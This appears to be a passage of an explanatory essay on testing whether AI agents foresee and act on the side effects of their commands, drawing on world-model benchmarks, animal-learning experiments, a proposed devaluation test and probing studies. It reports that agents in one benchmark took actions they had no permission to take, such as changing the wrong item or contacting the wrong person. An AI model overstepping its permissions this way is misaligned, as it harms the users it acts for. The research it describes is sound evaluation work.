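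Their own tests compare pairs of sequences. In the *compression* test, both sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after each. In the *distinction* test, the sequences lead to different states, so the model should allow some continuations after one but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1 per cent.

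Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, based on taxi data. They tried the shortest routes, routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and random walks. In every case, nearly 100 per cent of the turns that the network rated most likely were legal.

| Training routes | Compression: pairs treated alike | Distinction: true differences found | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours |
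|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue the route from there. The networks trained on efficient routes nearly always failed because they had learned which turns usually follow which, but not where those turns led. The network trained on random walks, which include turns a sensible driver would never take, could recover from the random turns. A terminal agent trained only on the work of competent administrators is more like the networks trained on efficient routes.

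The compression test may be too strict to predict practical failures on its own. The network trained on random walks failed it half the time but handled these detours perfectly. A network can fail a pair by assigning a small probability to one impossible turn, even if it would hardly ever take that turn.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further clues for both only 21 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this score is mainly of historical interest, but the tests still apply to newer models.

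On a server, a tester could delete the dataset and then clear the cache in one run, and reverse the order in another. The two disks would hold the same files, so the model should predict the same reply to any later command that reads them. For the distinction test, the tester would delete only the dataset in one run and clear only the cache in the other. The model should predict that a later attempt to open a recording from the dataset will fail only in the first run.

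In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine how a trained model adapts to a new task. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and changed depending on the data it was applied to. In the board game Othello, networks tended to group together positions with the same legal next moves, even when the positions themselves differed.

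The network in the orbit study predicted well on the task it was trained on, which didn't include forces. The result shows that accurate predictions can come from rules that work only for one kind of question. The Othello result is closer to the disk-space problem, because the networks tended to treat different states as the same when the differences matter only later.

### Forecasting side effects

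Some benchmarks from 2026 directly test whether a model can predict what an action will affect. In *MongoBench*, a model sees about eight database records and a search condition, and has to name every record that matches. If an agent used the condition to delete records, it would delete the ones that match. Each of the 300 questions combines three or four of MongoDB's less obvious rules, and the correct answers come from a real database. The table shows percentages of questions. The "missed" column is estimated from the error rates and types that Chen and colleagues report.

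| Model | Exactly right | Missed at least one record | Exactly right with a list of rules | Exactly right with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | 1.5 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1 | 10 | 93.2 | 100 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3 | 12 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1 | 6 | 95.3 | 92.1 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have newer models, which may do better. The models also had different amounts of reasoning, so the ranking is approximate. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 92 per cent of individual records correctly, yet got the whole answer right only 70 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate overall, but more often left out a record that matched the condition. Gemini mostly erred by including records that didn't match, which would be less dangerous before a deletion.

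Three of the models each wrote 100 of the questions and got between 10 and 31 per cent of their own questions wrong. A model can therefore write a valid command without knowing what the command will do, though these commands were designed to be tricky. When DeepSeek's model and Gemini were given a short list of the relevant rules, they scored above 93 per cent, so many of their errors came from not knowing the rules.

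Two models answered every question correctly when they had a tool that ran the search without deleting anything. Running a harmless preview, where one exists, is better than relying on a prediction, but the agent has to preview the right command. On 28 per cent of questions, Gemini ran only searches that differed from the one it was given, and it got about 22 questions wrong as a result.

Many side effects cannot be previewed in this way. Su and colleagues study changes to one part of a software system that break other parts, even though the changed part passes all its own tests. The usual method uses a map of the dependencies between parts to flag everything connected to the change. On unfamiliar artificial systems, this method had an F1 score of 0.431, compared with 0.571 for a language model trained on the results of earlier changes. The model did worse than the usual method where the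 map was complete, but better where the map left out connections.

In a separate test on real software libraries, a 3-billion-parameter coding agent listed 28 per cent of the parts that its changes would break. After this training, it listed 50 per cent, and a larger model might do better. The test did not compare this training with ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the gain may have come from extra training of any kind. Su and colleagues also found that forecasts with the same F1 score could lead to better or worse decisions, depending on where the errors were.

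*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of interventions in simulated worlds with many players, and checks their answers with a game engine. It concludes that current language models are good at extending trends but weak at simulating causes. A benchmark that only tested predictions of what would happen next could miss this weakness.

Safety benchmarks often have models judge actions without predicting their effects. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) had models classify 324 possible computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe before each was carried out. The best model reached 79.9 per cent accuracy, and accuracy dropped substantially on actions from tasks with added hazards. But a model can label a command unsafe because it resembles others with that label, without knowing what the command would do. A test of foresight would also need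 to have the model predict what the command would change.

Other benchmarks record what agents do, but not whether they foresaw the side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent did something it had no permission to do, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was highest, at 38.8 per cent, when the request was ambiguous. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, it was 12.8 per cent.

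## Testing whether foresight guides the choice

A model can pass every test of prediction without using its predictions to choose its actions. Language model researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

Psychologists wanted to know whether rats act on what they expect, but rats can't say what they expect. So the psychologists changed something about the outcome of an action and checked whether the action changed too.

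### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, which psychologists call *goal-directed* action. The press may also be a *habit*, triggered simply by the sight of the lever because pressing it led to food in the past.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two with a test now known as *outcome devaluation*. They trained rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. One group was then taught to dislike the lever's food, and a control group was taught to dislike the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the lever's food was sucrose pellets, and the rats learned to dislike it because an injection of lithium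 chloride made the rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

The rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the control group. They couldn't have learned to press less during the test, because pressing produced no food. They must have connected the lever with a particular food and taken account of their new dislike of it. The control group had about as strong an aversion to a different food, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

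Suppose every press yields a pellet worth 1, and the illness reduces a pellet's worth to 0.1. An animal acting from habit still values pressing at 1, while one using foresight recalculates the value as 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 without pressing again.

A change in a reward's value doesn't always affect every action that leads to it. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a row for sucrose, then made them ill once. The rats cut back on the second action, which came just before the sucrose, but performed the first as often as before. They cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. A test that measures only one action could therefore miss foresight that affects the other.

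The amount of training can matter too. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to act in a goal-directed way after moderate training and out of habit after extensive training. The effect is less certain in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through extra training.

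### Making the action pointless

Another test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the reward as attractive as before but breaks its link to the action. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. He set one probability of reward for each second in which a rat pressed the lever and another for each second in which it did not.

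*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a typical version. At first, a rat has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenters then add free pellets, with the same 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press. The usual measure of the link is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press),

which falls from 0.05 to 0. In a 20-minute session, a rat can now expect about 60 pellets whether it presses every second or never.

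A rat that foresees getting the food without pressing has no reason to press. A rat acting from simple habit would continue, because food still follows pressing as often as before. Rats do tend to press less once the free food arrives, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than devaluation provides. The rats experience the new arrangement, so a habit learner that also tracked the value of waiting would slow down too. For the disk-space agent, the equivalent would be a scheduled job that frees 20 gigabytes every night whether or not the agent deletes anything.

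### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which habit and foresight repeatedly lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. Choosing A led to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue one otherwise, while B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, and each option's chance of paying money changed slowly over the session.

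To see what each strategy predicts, treat each screen as a single option and suppose that both start with a value of 0.5. A win moves an estimate a fifth of the way to 1, and a loss moves it a fifth of the way to 0. Habit updates the value of the symbol that the person chose. Foresight updates the value of the screen, then calculates

V(A) = 0.7 × V(red) + 0.3 × V(blue),

and the reverse for B.

| After choosing A | Habit: values of A and B | Habit's next choice | Foresight: values of A and B | Foresight's next choice |
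|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red screen (common), win | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.57, 0.53 | A |
| Red screen (common), loss | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.43, 0.47 | B |
| Blue screen (rare), win | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.53, 0.57 | B |
| Blue screen (rare), loss | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.47, 0.43 | A |

The two strategies lead to different choices only after an option leads to the screen it rarely produces. If A happens to lead to the blue screen and a win, a learner relying on habit is more likely to choose A again, but one using foresight is more likely to choose B because it leads to blue more often.

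People used both habit and foresight. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to the common or the rare screen. In the best-fitting version of the model, the median person weighted habit at 61 per cent and foresight at 39 per cent.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that planning ahead does not improve performance in this task. Someone who shows only the habit pattern may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to do so.

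### Using these tests on artificial agents

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a two-step task modified so that planning yields more reward. The network learned through ordinary model-free reward training, yet its choices showed the foresight pattern. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented the task to GPT-3 as text and concluded that GPT-3 also relied on a model of the task. *CogBench* (2024) includes the test in a benchmark for language models.

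This is weak evidence of foresight. A network that has played the task many times can learn to repeat its first choice after a common win or a rare loss and otherwise switch. This fixed rule produces every choice in the foresight column without predicting anything. GPT-3's training data might also have included descriptions of the task, which had been in the scientific literature for a decade.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test for reinforcement-learning agents that is closer to devaluation. In the simplified version described in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), an agent learns to head for a place with a reward of 4 instead of another with a reward of 2. The reward of 4 then drops to 1. The agent gets no signal of the change and gathers new experience only near that place. An agent that plans with a model should now head for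 the other place from anywhere on the map, while a habit learner would change course only near where it had seen the lower reward.

The original measure came from a later phase, when the agent could explore the whole map again. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that most learners adapt at that point, whether or not they have a model. The test is informative earlier, before the agent can practise the new route.

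### A devaluation test for the disk-space agent

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a devaluation experiment for AI agents but haven't run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, make an outcome worthless, then test both without feedback. A developer could test the disk-space agent in a similar way.

The test needs a command that the agent normally prefers. Suppose the server has a slow connection, so clearing the package cache requires three hours of downloading, while deleting the build folder requires one hour of recompiling. During training, the reward is 1 for freeing enough space, minus a penalty for the deletion. This gives 0.9 for the build folder, 0.7 for the cache and 0 for the dataset. By the end of training, the agent deletes the build folder in 90 of 100 runs.

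The developer then freezes the agent's weights and starts a new run with a notice that the source code is gone, so the build folder can no longer be regenerated. The deletion command works as before, but the loss is now permanent and carries a penalty of 1. An agent that considers the effects of its commands will rate deleting the build folder at 0 and clearing the cache at 0.7, so it will clear the cache. An agent acting from habit will still rate deleting the build folder at its old value of 0.9.

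Some copies of the agent should instead receive a notice about something irrelevant, such as a folder of old manuals that can no longer be regenerated. This does the same job as the aversion to the other food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment. The software ends each run at the first deletion command, before any output appears, and then restores the server. These are the results one might expect:

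| What drives the agent | Build folder deleted, no notice | After the notice about manuals | After the notice about the build folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Foresight | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| General caution after any notice | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

### Following the notice instead of the forecast

Even a drop from 90 to 5 wouldn't prove that the agent used what it had learned about effects. A language model's training text includes many warnings that something is irreplaceable, followed by advice to leave it alone. The agent could therefore avoid any command containing the word "build" without predicting what the command would do.

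The developer can prevent this by giving the commands arbitrary names in training. For example, *amber* might delete the build folder and *slate* might clear the cache, and the agent could discover this only by running them and looking at the disk. If the agent stops using *amber* after a notice about the build folder, it is probably using what it learned about *amber*'s effect. A copy that never saw the results of the commands should not change its behavior in this way.

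A second version of the notice could use the same alarming words but describe a harmless situation, such as a build folder that can no longer be regenerated but has a complete copy in the archive. An agent that reacts to the wording will still avoid *amber*, while one that considers the effect can keep using it.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest another control, a *told copy*, which is the same model before training with the training history written out in its context. If the told copy makes the same switch, a description of the commands is enough to produce the result, so the test hasn't shown that training added anything. They also suggest devaluing the outcome without announcing it. In the disk example, the agent could try to recompile the software in a separate task and find the source code missing. It would then have to work out what this means for the build folder.

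If the agent keeps deleting the build folder, habit is only one possible explanation:

| Other explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| It never learned what the command does | Ask another copy which folder *amber* removes |
| It missed or disbelieved the notice | Ask another copy whether anyone can rebuild the folder |
| It doesn't mind a permanent loss | Offer two unfamiliar commands that differ only in whether the loss is permanent |
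| It can't carry out the alternative | Tell it to clear the cache and see whether it succeeds |

The questions should go to separate copies of the agent, because asking it about the folder just before it acts might remind it to use what it knows. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point behind the last check, which is that consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour. It therefore tests an agent's basic abilities before changing the environment.

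### Accurate forecasts that agents leave unused

A simpler test of whether agents use predictions is to offer them correct ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can interpret images consult a simulator before acting. The four tasks were FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigating a simulated home and controlling a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate. The table shows, in per cent, average success rates and the share of tasks in which the model ran at least one simulation.

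| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available | Tasks in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

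Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and had the largest drop. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate every action first, average success fell further on all four tasks.

The two GPT-5 models are the exception. GPT-5 rose from 77 to 89 per cent on FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban, although its average barely changed. The Sokoban figures are consistent with a set of 64 puzzles, which would mean GPT-5 went from solving 4 to solving 9. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier and left out Claude and Gemini, so newer agents may do better.

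Qian and colleagues examined individual cases, with GPT-4o's help, to find out what went wrong. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept planning without making progress. Many also used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several actions. Success was lower in tasks with more simulations, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, since a model may run more simulations when it is already failing.

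The study tests whether a model can use an outside source of forecasts, which is a different skill from using the knowledge in its own weights. The model has to decide when to simulate, interpret the result and distinguish simulated events from real ones. A model might struggle with these tasks and still make good use of the knowledge in its weights.

### When a model works out the answer and does something else

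Other studies compare a model's reasoning with its next action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tests models on slot machines with unknown payouts. The model has to calculate a score for each machine that favours high average payouts and machines it has rarely tried. The study measures whether the model's calculations identify the machine with the highest score ("knowing") and whether the model then chooses that machine ("doing").

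*PaperGuide* (2026) ran this test with three arms, in 64 environments of 50 decisions each. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7 per cent of decisions, and it chose the right arm in 41.6 per cent of those. Random choice would be right a third of the time. After training as an agent that reads research papers, the model reasoned correctly in 16.5 per cent of decisions and chose the right arm in 50.3 per cent of those.

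Models that reason at length before acting may be better at acting on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool with whether they call one. Its measure is the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for a standard Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and 1.96 points for the version that reasons first. Some of the gap could remain, because the two kinds of error cancel out. If a model recognised the need for a tool but didn't call one in 10 per cent of cases, and called one without recognising the need in another 10 per cent, the difference would be zero.

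In both tests, "knowing" means recognising the right action, not foreseeing what an action will cause. A test of foresight also has to allow for what the agent could have known. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with an all-knowing planner mixes up failures to know with failures to act on knowledge. Its reference planner receives only the information the agent has. Likewise, if nothing on the server reveals whether the dataset has a backup, the fair comparison is with the best agent that doesn't know either.

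### Reading a prediction and changing it

Behaviour can only suggest how an agent made its choice. To look inside a network, researchers often use a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Before a command runs, a probe for the disk-space agent might use this activity to predict whether the command will lose data.

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Suppose that the activity contains two numbers, h₁ for the space a command would free and h₂ for the chance that it would lose data. A probe could read h₂ perfectly in both of these networks:

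- In the first, the score for issuing the command is 2h₁, so the forecast of a loss has no influence.
- In the second, the score is 2h₁ − 3h₂, so the forecast counts against the command.

Telling the two networks apart requires changing h₂ and observing what the agent does. Lowering h₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 has no effect on the first network. In the second, it raises the command's score by 2.4, which multiplies the odds of the command relative to any alternative by about 11. This is an intervention in the same sense as before, but on the network instead of the server. Similarly, Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses them.

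A probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. A large probe could learn to predict from a command's text that the command deletes files, even if the agent had never learned this. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes that are given only the original input.

Any large change to a network's activity can disrupt its behaviour, so researchers compare the effect of an intervention with that of a random change of the same size. They should also check that the intervention leaves the agent's other abilities intact. If the intervention doesn't change the agent's choice, the agent may still be using the prediction, because the network may also store the same information somewhere the researchers didn't change.

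### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on an agent that learned Sokoban through model-free reward training. Sokoban suits this purpose because one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers and goes through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

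The researchers trained probes on the network's activity to predict two things about each square. One was whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. The other was whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 weights, yet it did far better than probes trained on the board itself.

Together, these readings from the whole board formed routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately, so it was evidently still improving its plan while it waited.

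For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

new activity = old activity + probe weights.

An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent had two possible routes and 200 in which a box did. The table compares the interventions' success rates, in per cent, with those of random changes of a similar size.

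| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random changes often worked too, so the comparison was necessary, but changes based on the probe's weights worked much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent's internal plans guide its moves. The same information appeared in the network at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

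It is less clear that the agent chooses by weighing predicted consequences. The probes detect the agent's own future moves and pushes, so the weights for "never" may work as an instruction to stay off a square rather than as a forecast. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which it dropped a bad plan. A more direct test would change only a predicted result, such as whether a box will get stuck, and check whether the plan changes. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan this way.

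### Beliefs and actions in language models

The most comparable study of language models is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), from the University of Cambridge. The agents moved around simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated what the agents believed about the grid, both by asking them and by using probes. They then inferred from the agents' behaviour how much the agents valued each action.

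The agents often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their actions reflected them, so some of their mistakes probably came from failing to use information they had. An agent's preference for one action sharpened at around a particular point in its reasoning, and the uncertainty it reported fell at about the same time. But individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action the agent preferred.

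The researchers also inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and then forced the agent to choose. Its action followed the inserted text. This comes close to a test missing from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which didn't change a written prediction to see whether the choice would change. However, the inserted reasoning could also contain hints about what to do, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a forecast.

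Changing the network's internal activity while an agent was reasoning gave only limited control over its action, in contrast to the Sokoban results. The agents may rely more on what they have written than on the activity the researchers changed, or the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network. The study's measurements can show that an agent has information and acts against it, but they can't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.
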